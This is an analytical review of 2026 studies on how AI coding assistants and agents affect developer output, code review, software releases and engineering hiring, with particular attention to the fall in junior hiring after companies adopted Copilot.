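Suppose a trial shows that engineers with AI complete 27% more tasks than colleagues without it. A company with a fixed list of features to build could then manage with fewer engineers, while a company with an endless backlog might keep them all, yet the trial result would be the same at both. A trial inside one company can't show what happens to jobs, because management sets the product plan, the budget and the number of jobs for both groups at once. If the tool persuades managers to cut a tenth of the staff, they cut from both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the cuts.

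Accenture ran another Copilot experiment but abandoned it after a layoff hit 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues treat the layoff as a disruption to the experiment and don't attribute it to AI. They put the data in an appendix because records of who had used Copilot were missing. Using a rough guess at who had used it, they estimate that pull requests fell 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this estimate lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

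Pull request counts are also a flawed measure of productivity, because a developer can triple the count by splitting one change into three, and a pull request that fixes a typo counts as much as one that wins a customer. Researchers haven't agreed on anything better. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of coding assistants, with a typical study using five. METR's method of defining the tasks before randomising avoids inflated counts, but it doesn't measure whether the tasks were worth doing.

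Measuring activity alone can be misleading, because activity can rise without an increase in finished work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave Claude Code for two months to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who hadn't been using coding agents. Six months on, they had 14% more new empirical projects than the control group but had produced no more papers. Papers take a long time, so the extra projects may still lead to some.

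Trials can also miss the extra work that AI creates for other people, such as code review. Suppose a group of engineers each spend 6.4 hours a week reviewing code, the figure from the earlier survey of developers' time, and a random half of them get AI. If that half submits 26% more pull requests and everyone shares the reviewing, each person's review time grows by 13%, or 50 minutes a week. Both halves lose the same 50 minutes, so comparing them doesn't measure the loss. Once the whole company has AI, everyone loses an hour and 40 minutes, and the gain per engineer is smaller than the trial estimated. Randomising whole teams, as Microsoft did for about two-thirds of its participants, accounts for the reviewing that stays inside a team. Agents may make the problem worse. In observational data from 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review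 took longer and reviewers sent more changes back after companies adopted agents.

Trials are also too short to show much effect on headcount. The ones at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer lasted two to eight months. At the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's data, the estimated slowdown in hiring would have lowered technical headcount by about 1.3% after eight months. Companies' incentive to keep a control group without AI for longer has weakened since 2023, when Microsoft's developers started asking for Copilot.

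### A trial that could answer the question

To measure how coding agents affect headcount, researchers would have to randomise whole companies, or divisions with their own budgets, product plans and power to hire, because staffing decisions are made at that level. Some would get agents, or a large discount on them, and others would wait. After two or three years, the researchers would compare hires, departures and headcount, separately for junior and senior engineers. They would also need a measure of what each company or division shipped.

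How many companies would that take? A standard rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is

n = 16 × (s / d)²

where n is the number of companies in each group, s is the standard deviation of the outcome across companies, and d is the difference to detect. Engineering headcount grows and shrinks for all sorts of reasons, so suppose that its change over the period has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

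| Difference in headcount | Companies per group |
|---|---|
| 21% (every hour saved becomes a job cut) | 15 |
| 10% | 64 |
| 3.5% | about 520 |
| 2% | 1,600 |

A trial of a few dozen companies would be enough to detect cuts on the scale that Dorsey predicts, but detecting the gradual reduction in hiring that Raymond and Dillon estimate would take a thousand or more. These sample sizes are for a trial in which every company offered the tool uses it and no company in the other group does. If the offer raises use by only 50 percentage points, the difference in headcount halves and the trial needs four times as many companies.

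By late 2026, it would be hard to find software companies willing to go without agents for two years, and those that agreed would be unusual. Randomising the amount of AI looks more practical. Researchers could vary companies' budgets for agents, or give some companies a stronger model earlier, much as METR did with individuals. Such a trial would compare using more AI with using less, which is also the choice most companies now face.

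Raymond and Dillon warn that even in a trial of this kind, jobs that only moved between firms could look like jobs created by AI, if firms with better agents won customers from the rest. To detect this, researchers would have to randomise entire markets, so that competing firms all got the tool or all went without. That may be possible for local web agencies, but software that sells worldwide has only one market, so there would be no control group.

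## How much of the coding gain reaches shipped software

A productivity trial usually ends when the programmer finishes the task, but the code reaches users only after someone has reviewed, merged and released it. Three studies from 2026 follow the work further. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and Chen and Stratton tracked 718 firms. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked one software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling engineers' output. None of these researchers could assign AI at random, so they estimated what the same people would have produced without it.

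### From lines of code to releases

Developers often adopt a coding tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all the extra output to the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as busy but never adopted the tool. For someone who first used Claude Code in the second week of June 2025, for example, the match would be a developer who submitted a pull request in the same week of June 2024 and had made a similar number of commits over the previous twelve weeks. The researchers then compared how much each person's output changed, relying mainly on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had worn off.

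The comparison developers come from a year earlier because, by 2025, many people who showed no public sign of using AI were probably using it in private. As a result, the estimated effect of the tool also includes anything else that raised activity on GitHub between the two years. To gauge this error, the researchers applied the method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits stayed 23% higher after people adopted Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. By comparison, commits rose 109% after people adopted supervised agents.

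The table shows the change in each kind of output per developer. The last column adds the changes for the three generations of tools, as Demirer and colleagues do. Some totals are a point off because of rounding.

| Output | Autocomplete (2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | Unsupervised agents (2025) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
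| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once supervised agents are added, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. With all three, projects rise by about 50% and releases by 30%, a sixth of the gain in commits. If the workload is fixed, a 180% gain per engineer would let a company cut 64% of its engineers, while a 30% gain would let it cut 23%. Internal figures such as Meta's 30% rise in output per engineer are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage the company measured.

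The totals also combine tools from different years. Autocomplete accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points for releases, and Demirer and colleagues measured that part on people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022. People who adopted agents in 2025 probably already had autocomplete, so multiplying the autocomplete gain by the combined gain from agents is as reasonable as adding the two. Multiplying gives 3.3 times as many commits (1.36 × 2.43) and about a third more releases (1.10 × 1.20), so commits still rise far more than releases.

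For staffing, a bigger problem is that these figures average each developer's percentage gain. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce 11% more commits. In the data, supervised agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers, who had been making fewer than one every two weeks, and by 62% for the most active quarter, who had been making about 21 a week. Full-time engineers at a company probably resemble the most active group more.

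The releases figure is the least reliable in the table because most developers hadn't released anything in the weeks before adoption, and the researchers had to leave them out. It also varies by tool, with releases rising 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish software, or it may have attracted developers who were more likely to finish it anyway.

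### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution by fitting their pass-through formula to the autocomplete figures. They started from the 228% rise in lines of code, assumed that every later stage works the same way, and found the two parameter values that best reproduced the other five gains. The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25, with each stage relying on the previous one's output for about three-quarters of its own (θ = 0.75). The table shows the formula's results with those values for autocomplete and supervised agents.

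| Stage | Autocomplete, formula | Autocomplete, measured | Supervised agents, formula | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The formula fits the autocomplete data well, which isn't surprising because it has two adjustable parameters and only five numbers to fit. For agents, it predicts almost the same rise in releases as for autocomplete, about 9%, even though agents produced far more code. This is because, with an elasticity this low, code beyond a certain amount adds almost nothing to releases. The actual rise with agents was twice that. Demirer and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents also help with the later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

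So 0.25 describes how people combined extra code with their own effort when their only help was autocomplete. The researchers call their production model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive. The estimate is reasonable evidence that extra code alone does little for users, but a company can't use it to predict how much an agent will help, because an agent does more than produce extra code.

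### More apps, no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and the monthly number then rose to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then rose again to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no such increase.

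The number of new apps released each month grew, but their total use in their first three months stayed roughly flat, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's. This suggests that the extra apps were not finding customers. Downloads of new Chrome extensions were falling quickly, but they had been falling before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

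Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the extra apps aren't better matches for people with unusual needs, since such people would at least have got them past ten ratings. That goes a little too far, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Some of the extra apps probably found a small audience, at the expense of other apps.

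The researchers can't say whether the new apps are worse or people have no more attention to give. Agents had been widely available for little more than a year when the data ended, and a new app can take longer than that to catch on. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects cheaper software to create engineering jobs, though the app stores don't include software that companies write for their own use.

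### Completed work inside firms

Chen and Stratton can see some of that private work in data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries, and the progress of tasks in Jira, a widely used issue tracker.

Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on firms having adopted AI tools at different times. It compares the change in output at firms that had adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't yet. This works if output at the two sets of firms would otherwise have followed the same path. They argue that it would have, because adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots take, and those delays have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This is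 reasonable, though a firm that expects to grow may also push a purchase through faster.

| Output per firm | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three gains from agents are statistically significant, but the only significant gain from assistants is in commits. The agent gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely open the tool.

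To find out whether the extra code became software, the researchers counted the Jira issues that firms resolved (an issue is resolved once its code is in live use) and the larger projects, called epics, that firms completed. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, so at most about half of the 23% gain in pull requests became completed work. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) overstates this in its headline, since the data are compatible with a rise of 5% or even 10% in completed work.

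Engineers with agents might have taken on larger issues, in which case counting issues would miss some of the gain. Chen and Stratton tested this by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

Jellyfish offered several explanations in January 2026, when an earlier version of the study covered 500 companies. Engineers may have used the time they saved to test and tidy old code, the benefits may take longer to appear, or cautious companies may have used AI mainly for low-risk work such as bug backlogs. The last could explain a lack of new features but not a flat count of resolved issues, because companies usually record bugs as issues.

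These figures are from the August 2026 version of the paper. A November revision extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms and 445 million events (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). The extension adds five months in which companies were using newer agents.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. They could use the code editor Cursor, and later Claude Code, with no spending limit. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

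The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Over the last nine months of that period, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues used the same kind of staggered comparison as Chen and Stratton, but for developers instead of firms. They compared the change in a developer's pull requests after the developer started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew with the amount of AI-written code the developer had accumulated. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use.

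The rest of the increase came at about the same time for everyone, in early 2026, including people with no recorded AI use. He and colleagues think the true effect of AI is between 1.46 and 2.09 times, depending on how much of that shared rise came from better models, automated reviewers and AI tools that left no logs. AI certainly reached some of the people with no recorded use, since about a third of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

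The gain could be smaller than the low end of that range. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who haven't adopted yet, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect because so few people were still without AI by early 2026. That is plausible, but it also means there was hardly anyone left to compare adopters with when output rose most.

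Gains also varied widely with how much developers used AI. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Very productive developers may find more uses for the tools, so pushing everyone to use AI heavily might not produce the same gains.

When managers set a target for a number, employees can raise the number without doing more work. He et al. looked for signs of this and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made it shrink. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so developers weren't padding the count with routine maintenance. Output rose when each person began to use AI and barely moved when the order went out. The longer pull requests may partly reflect wordier code, and nobody measured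 what the extra features were worth to customers.

### Who reads the extra code

At the same company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company mostly coped by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

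These percentages suggest that each reviewer looked at about 60% more changes, while the review load doubled. Most of the increase was approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Changes labelled as AI-made took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same person in the same month. They also drew 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. In Chen and Stratton's wider sample, reviews also became slower and drew more comments, but reviewers asked for revisions more often too. One company that was letting many changes skip human review may not be a good guide to what careful review of agents' code involves.

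The company's users don't seem to have suffered, at least in the short run. Reverts, in which a team undoes a change it has already merged, stayed at about the same share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-made change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the number of reverts per developer rose by about 40% because there were so many more changes. Reverts also only reflect faults that someone noticed and quickly decided to undo, so they would miss problems from hard-to-maintain code, which take longer to appear.

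If the company could drop much of its human review without harming quality, some of that review was never necessary, and the review bottleneck will protect fewer engineering jobs than skeptics of the cuts expect. But if the harm is only slow to appear, the company's engineers will later have to repair code that nobody read.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, run by the publisher LeadDev. Half said that pull requests per developer had gone up by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. At 47% of respondents' organisations, agents review code they wrote themselves. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit,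 sells an AI reviewer, so it had an interest in finding that review is a problem.

Data from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically, point the same way and don't rely on anyone's opinion. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes 28 million automated runs, in which activity was heavy on the separate branches where developers work but flat or falling on the main branch, where finished changes go. The article also cites Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, whose team has better access to coding agents than almost anyone. She said that writing code rarely slows her team down now, but verification, review and security do.

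Some of the extra work falls on people who didn't ask for the code. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found engineers helping co-workers who had produced half-working software with AI, according to Scientific American. The magazine also says some open-source projects report more low-quality AI submissions. Counting pull requests makes the person who submitted the code look productive but leaves out the work of whoever fixed it.

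### Longer working weeks

Output per week can rise because people work faster or because they work more. He and colleagues could check this because every action on a pull request is timestamped. The average developer was active on 14.1 days a month before the target and on 15.2 days in April 2026. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. If total activity grew in line with pull requests, night and weekend work more than tripled.

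The researchers estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the total gain. They call this an upper limit because someone who submits more pull requests is more likely to have submitted one on any given day, even without working more days. But counting days misses longer hours on days the person already worked. Some of the evening activity may also be people approving what an agent did while they had dinner, which takes less effort than working late but isn't quite time off.

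Taking a fifth off the 46% estimate leaves a gain of about 35%, so longer hours don't explain most of it. But if a manager justifies a smaller team with output that depends partly on people working an extra day a month, the remaining engineers have to keep working that extra day while covering for the colleagues who left.

### Why one company did better than 718 firms

The apparent success at the company with the target and the apparent disappointment at the firms in the Jellyfish data conflict less than they seem to.

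| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Over 100,000 developers in public projects | 718 firms | 802 developers at one company |
| Comparison | Similar developers a year earlier | Firms that hadn't yet adopted | Colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed |
| Change in pull requests | +65% (supervised agents) | +23% (agents) | +46% (Cursor and Claude Code) |
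| Latest stage measured | Releases: +20% (supervised agents) | Completed issues and projects: no clear change, at most +12% | Merged pull requests |

Pull requests are the only outcome that all three teams measured, and the company's result falls between the other two on that measure. Its result looks better mainly because He et al. had no data on completed issues or releases, where the gains shrank in the other two studies. Chen and Stratton would also have reported a success if they had stopped at pull requests.

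The company also had the unusual advantages of a young codebase, unlimited budgets and managers who wanted AI to work. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. An insurer with thirty years of accumulated code would probably gain less. He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

Individual gains also look smaller when researchers average them over a firm. If half of a firm's engineers used an agent and each submitted 46% more pull requests, the firm would submit 23% more, assuming everyone had been equally productive before. This is the increase Chen and Stratton found. Their data may therefore reflect similar individual gains among fewer engineers, in which case the firm-wide effect should grow as more engineers adopt the tools.

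No single count measures what customers receive. A team that ships a new version every two weeks makes 26 releases a year whether each contains three improvements or six, so users can get twice as much with no change in the number of releases. Many online services release small changes continuously and have no numbered versions to count. Completed issues are closer to what a manager means by finished work, and because Chen and Stratton also check the size of those issues, theirs is the most convincing of the three output measures. But their check measures how long the work would take, which can differ from how much anyone wants it.

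Even so, the studies that measured later stages all found that much of the gain disappears between writing code and delivering software. They cover different people, use different comparisons and have different weaknesses, so a single shared error is unlikely to explain this. The size of the loss is far less certain.

### What happened to the number of engineers

Chen and Stratton also measured employment, using LinkedIn profiles to count all of a firm's employees and activity in the Jellyfish data to count its engineers. After firms adopted agents, neither number changed by an amount the researchers could attribute to AI. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and of more than 13.8% in engineering employment.

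If a firm turned a 23% gain in pull requests entirely into job cuts, it would need about 19% fewer engineers. The engineering estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall that large. But completed work rose by at most 12%, and turning that gain entirely into job cuts would mean about 11% fewer engineers, which the data don't rule out. The data are also compatible with the slow decline that Raymond and Dillon's hiring estimates imply, a gap of about 2% after a year.

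The tighter limit on total employment helps rule out large engineering cuts only if engineers make up a large part of the firm. If no other jobs change and engineers are a fifth of the staff, losing 13.8% of them lowers total employment by 2.8%, just inside the limit. If they are half the staff, the limit rules out engineering cuts of more than about 6%.

He and colleagues didn't study headcount, but their figures imply that the number of people submitting code grew by about half, because total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level while pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times. Some of the newcomers may be managers who had gone back to programming, since managers had the largest gains of any group. Most were probably new hires or people who moved from other work. The company that came closest to the executives' promise of doubled output therefore ended up with more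 people writing software, although a business that was already growing would have hired some of them without AI.

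## What companies did with hiring and headcount

The software company with a target of doubling its output ended up with more people submitting code, but nobody knows how many it would have employed without AI. Raymond and Dillon come closest to answering that question for large employers. In a paper dated November 2026, they followed 5,414 companies that kept their code on GitHub's version for large organisations, from January 2021 to June 2025. The average company was 47 years old and had about 8,300 employees. Together, the companies employed around 38% of the US programming workforce.

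GitHub began selling Copilot to these customers in January 2023, and 62% had bought it by mid-2025. Raymond and Dillon tracked every purchase through GitHub's licence records. They counted hires, departures and headcount with data from Revelio Labs, which turns public LinkedIn profiles into employment histories. Copilot was a coding assistant in those years, so the results are limited evidence about agents. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which is a possible conflict of interest, though a fall in hiring of beginners is an unfavourable finding for a company that sells to programmers.

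### Contract dates instead of a lottery

Before Copilot went on sale, the companies in this sample that eventually bought it were already larger, hired faster and employed a higher share of software engineers than the others. Assigning Copilot at random would remove those differences, but researchers can't do that with thousands of multinationals, so Raymond and Dillon used the dates of the companies' existing GitHub contracts.

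At a large company, lawyers, security specialists and purchasing staff have to vet the supplier before engineers can install a tool that reads the company's code, and getting them together takes time. They already meet GitHub's sales staff about once a year to review the contract for storing code, so that meeting is the easiest time to add Copilot.

Suppose two similar insurers keep their code on GitHub and review their contracts every year, one in March and the other in October. When Copilot goes on sale in January 2023, the first can easily add it at its March review, while the second has to wait until October or arrange a separate purchase. Each insurer's review month dates from when it first signed, years earlier, so it should be unrelated to how many engineers the insurer wants in 2023. The second insurer's hiring between March and October is therefore a reasonable guide to what the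 first would have done without the easy opportunity to add Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon applied this idea in four steps:

1. They took the date of each company's first review after the launch from GitHub's records as of December 2022, so that later enthusiasm for Copilot couldn't change it.
2. They compared companies that had reached their review with companies that hadn't, in the same calendar months. A year after the review, a company was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot.
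3. They made the same comparison for hiring of technical staff, such as software, data and security engineers. Hiring was 7.6% lower a year after the review.
4. They divided the difference in hiring by the difference in purchases. If a review affects hiring only by prompting some companies to buy Copilot, those companies must account for the whole fall.

The division uses logarithms, so a 7.6% fall becomes −0.079. Dividing that by 0.193 gives −0.41, a fall of about 34%. With quarterly data, which Raymond and Dillon use for their headline figure, the same steps give −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34, or a fall of 29%. The 7.6% is an average over all companies that reached a review, while the 29% applies only to those that bought Copilot because of the review.

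The 29% estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The monthly estimate of 7.6% is statistically significant, with an interval of roughly 0.4% to 14%, but the quarterly fall of 7% isn't. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon reported a 36% fall among the companies that the review had prompted to buy, with an interval of 3% to 65%. The monthly equivalent in November is 34%, so the estimate has hardly changed, but the headline figure's interval now includes zero.

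### Accountants and pretend reviews

The method fails if contract reviews affect hiring for some reason other than Copilot, such as companies setting their hiring budgets at the same time of year. To test this, Raymond and Dillon moved every review date back by a year, to a time when companies couldn't buy Copilot. Hiring didn't fall by a statistically significant amount after these pretend reviews.

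This check is weaker than it sounds because the data from before the launch cover only two quarters after a pretend review. By then, hiring was about 3% lower following the pretend reviews and 5% lower following the real ones, and either difference could be due to chance. Raymond and Dillon reply that a budget cut would have reduced hiring sooner, whereas the real fall grew gradually as companies bought licences.

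A year after the companies' 2023 reviews, accountant hiring was about 4% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. It should have been lower if companies had frozen office hiring or bought other AI tools around the time of their reviews, because nearly all of them employ accountants and general AI tools can do some of accountants' work. A freeze confined to the IT department wouldn't affect accountants, but hiring for technical jobs that involve little coding didn't fall either.

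Two other results support the method. Among companies without Copilot, about 4% bought it each month before their review, with no rise as the date approached, and purchases jumped in the month of the review. Companies with early and late reviews were similar in their hiring, industries and mix of staff. Companies with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had pursued the biggest customers at the start of each year, but allowing for different trends by company size barely changed the estimates.

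A bigger worry is that the comparison group for the one-year estimates is limited to a minority of companies. Every company reaches the first anniversary of its review in 2024 or later, and most had already had a review by then because reviews are twelve months apart on average. The estimates depend on the companies whose first review came after 2023, and companies with such long gaps between reviews may be unusual in other ways.

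### What the fall in hiring did to headcount

A year after the review, departures were 2.9% higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the estimate rules out a rise of more than about 12%. Companies also had 14% fewer technical job adverts open, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Each advert stayed up about as long as before, which suggests companies wanted fewer people, since adverts would have stayed up longer if they were struggling to hire.

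At the average company, with 823 technical workers and 17.7 hires a month, the 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, which would leave the technical workforce about 2% smaller. Raymond and Dillon directly estimate that headcount fell 1.6%, which is close to that figure but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The lack of a detectable change in headcount therefore isn't evidence that hiring held up.

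The effect is larger at the companies that bought Copilot because of their review. If such a company is average in size, a 29% cut in hiring means about five fewer hires a month, or 62 over a year, which is 7.5% of its technical staff. The first-year total would be lower because the fall in hiring built up gradually. Even at the full rate, the company would need almost three years to cut its technical staff by 21%, the reduction that follows from a 26% productivity gain and a fixed workload.

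### The juniors companies stopped hiring

The fall wasn't spread evenly. The table gives quarterly estimates a year after the review, and its last two columns cover the companies that bought Copilot because of the review.

| New hires | Change at all reviewed companies | Change at companies the review prompted to buy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
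| Junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Junior hiring fell most, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude from the table alone that juniors did worse than experienced engineers. Raymond and Dillon have a better test, comparing jobs that involve different amounts of coding. They gave a language model LinkedIn descriptions, without job titles, of jobs that began before Copilot's launch and had it estimate the share of duties that Copilot could help with, such as writing, testing and debugging code. The average share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on physical products.

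Junior hiring fell further in jobs with more coding. The estimates were negative in all four of the most code-heavy roles and positive in the other four. Hiring of experienced workers did not follow this pattern. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant at the 1% level, and a general hiring freeze can't easily explain it, since a freeze would also have affected juniors who configure networks.

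Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that buying Copilot lowers this to 52%. Part of the drop comes from extra junior hiring in other roles, so a graduate who can't find a job writing code may have a better chance in infrastructure or security. But the estimates behind the 52% are noisy, and they give no confidence interval for it.

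This fits the argument that senior engineers keep work they used to delegate. Raymond and Dillon point out that juniors' coding tasks are often easy to specify, hand over and check separately, while experienced engineers' coding also involves design decisions and responsibility for other people's work. A tool can therefore replace juniors' tasks more easily, even if it speeds up both kinds of work equally. This means it can help novices most in an experiment and still reduce demand for them.

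Companies hired about as many experienced software engineers as before but became choosier. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, new hires were on average 1.3 years further past their first degree than they would have been otherwise, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hires fell by about 13%, while the number of posts filled by people who had worked at the company the year before didn't change detectably. An experienced engineer trying to move to one of these companies may have found fewer openings too.

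The estimated 1.3-year increase in experience is probably too high. Reviews had raised the share of companies with Copilot by only about 19 percentage points in those two quarters. If the whole effect came through Copilot, experienced hires at the companies that bought it because of a review had almost seven more years of experience (1.3 / 0.19) than the usual average of 8.7. The low end of the confidence interval implies about a year and a half more, which is easier to believe. The calculation also needs the year of each person's degree, which many LinkedIn profiles lack.

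Raymond and Dillon found no sign that companies moved hiring to India, the main offshore location for software work, but their estimates for India are too imprecise to rule it out.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at the sample companies fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon made three estimates of how much of the decline was due to Copilot, each under a different assumption.

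| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per company per quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Every company's hiring fell by the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only companies that bought because of a review hired less | 3.1 | 19% |
| Every buyer cut hiring by the same percentage as those companies | 8.1 | 51% |

The 19% is higher than the 10% because companies that buy Copilot hire more people than those that don't, so the same percentage cut eliminates more jobs. The 51% also includes companies that would have bought Copilot without waiting for a review. By 2024 about half of the companies in the sample had Copilot. If each of them cut hiring by 29%, the size of the whole slump, Copilot would explain about half of the slump.

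That last assumption is the hardest to defend. Companies that were quick to buy Copilot may have used it to build more software, in which case they cut hiring less than the companies that bought it only after being prompted. They may also have planned deeper cuts from the start, so 51% isn't a strict upper limit. All three figures are uncertain because the estimates behind them are, and they don't account for people who found jobs elsewhere when a sample company didn't hire them. Raymond and Dillon call them illustrative. Under any of these assumptions, about half or more of the slump had other causes, such as higher interest rates, the end of the hiring boom and the change in the tax treatment of software development.

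### Young workers beyond software

If AI reduces junior hiring, the effect should also appear outside companies that buy Copilot. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for it in payroll records from ADP. Their August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how well language models can do or speed up their tasks, then divided them into five equal groups.

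Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method. By the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points by June 2026.

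The gap comes from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have increased departures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these patterns aren't estimates of what AI caused, and they list several reasons for caution, including that the most exposed occupations employ many more graduates. Adjusting for this roughly halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Whether to adjust is debatable. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjusted figure is the better one. But if AI is good at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are looking for.

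The pandemic also raised the employment of young people in exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, by about 13 points at the peak in 2020. Their relative employment has since fallen 30 points from that peak. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 could be due to AI or something else.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, the group of industries most relevant to software, where both show a gap of more than 20 points.

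The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. This is good evidence that the slump in technology hiring doesn't explain the gap. But it also means that coding tools can't be the main cause, so the 19% can't be used as an estimate of AI's effect on junior programmers.

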